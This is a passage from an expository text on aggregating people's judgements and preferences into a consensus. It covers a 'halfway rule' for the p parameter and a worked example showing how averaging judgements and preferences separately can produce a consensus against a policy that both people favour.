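Lera-Leri and colleagues also define a halfway rule, whose consensus is equally far from the consensus for p = 1 and the consensus for unlimited p. The halfway value of p differs between judgements and preferences. When influence is based on population, p = 2.5 is on the egalitarian side for judgements and slightly on the utilitarian side for preferences. They therefore allow a different p for each.

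Combining the two parts separately creates a further problem. Suppose Ana cares only about freedom and Ben only about fairness, and the council proposes a new admissions system. Ana scores it 0.5 for freedom and −1 for fairness, while Ben scores it −1 for freedom and 0.5 for fairness. Each of them favours it because they score it 0.5 on the only value they care about.

Averaging their preferences gives freedom and fairness a weight of one half each, and averaging their judgements gives the new system −0.25 on both values. Multiplying weights by judgements, as we did for the school policies, gives the system a score of −0.25, so the consensus is against a policy that both of them want. If we had worked out each person's overall score before averaging, the result would have been 0.5. Ana and Ben's unanimity may be spurious in Mongin's sense, but averaging their guesses doesn't tell us who is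 wrong.
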